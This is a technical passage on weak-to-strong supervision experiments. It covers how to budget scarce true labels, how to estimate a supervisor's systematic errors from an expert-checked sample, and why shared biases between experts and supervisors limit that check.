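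A weak-supervision experiment should treat true labels as scarce. EleutherAI divided its data into four parts: true labels for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, weak labels for deciding when to stop, and true labels for the final test. A debiasing experiment needs a fifth part, a small set of true labels for choosing the bias-only model and its settings. Every method should get the same number of these labels. The experiment should also train a student directly on this set for comparison, since a developer with enough true labels may not need the weak ones.

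### Estimating uncaptured errors from a small trusted set

Outside an experiment, nobody knows which errors the supervisor makes. A developer could still estimate how many are uncaptured by having careful experts check a random sample of the weak labels:

1. Mark each label that the experts reject as a supervisor mistake.
2. Set aside the mistakes that the bias-only model predicts.
3. Train a separate model to predict the remaining mistakes from the input, and test it on examples it has not seen. If it does better than chance, some of the remaining mistakes are systematic.
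4. Count how many of the remaining mistakes the student repeats.

The third step is realistic for at least some tasks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was right. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers and applied it to five other sets. Given one right and one wrong answer from the supervisor, it ranked the right one higher 92% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter student trained only on the labels the network rated most likely to be right gained 7.1 points of accuracy over its untrained score. The gain was 0.9 points with randomly chosen supervisor labels and 7.4 with true labels.

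The network worked less well when the task's format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer would therefore need trusted labels from a task fairly similar to the one the student is learning.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a supervisor is 84% accurate, 1,000 trusted labels will reveal about 160 of its mistakes. If the bias-only model misses half of these and the student repeats half of the missed ones, the estimate of the share it repeats has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A mistake that affects one answer in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

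Choosing between supervisors may take fewer correct labels than measuring every error. Li and Cai show that, for the linear students they study, the number of labels needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved. There are always fewer of these unresolved differences than supervisors, however large the student is.

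A larger trusted set can't reveal errors that the experts share with the supervisor. If both prefer a confident tone, the experts approve the same bad answers, and the estimate misses those errors. It may even count correct answers as errors when a student resists the bias. More experts won't help if they share the preference, because disagreement between judges reveals only errors they don't share.

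EleutherAI concludes that checking a superhuman student would require "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision". Such a signal exists for some questions. A computer can check a formal proof, and later events can show whether a forecast was right. But a student that passes these checks may still repeat its supervisor's errors on questions where human judgment is the only standard.
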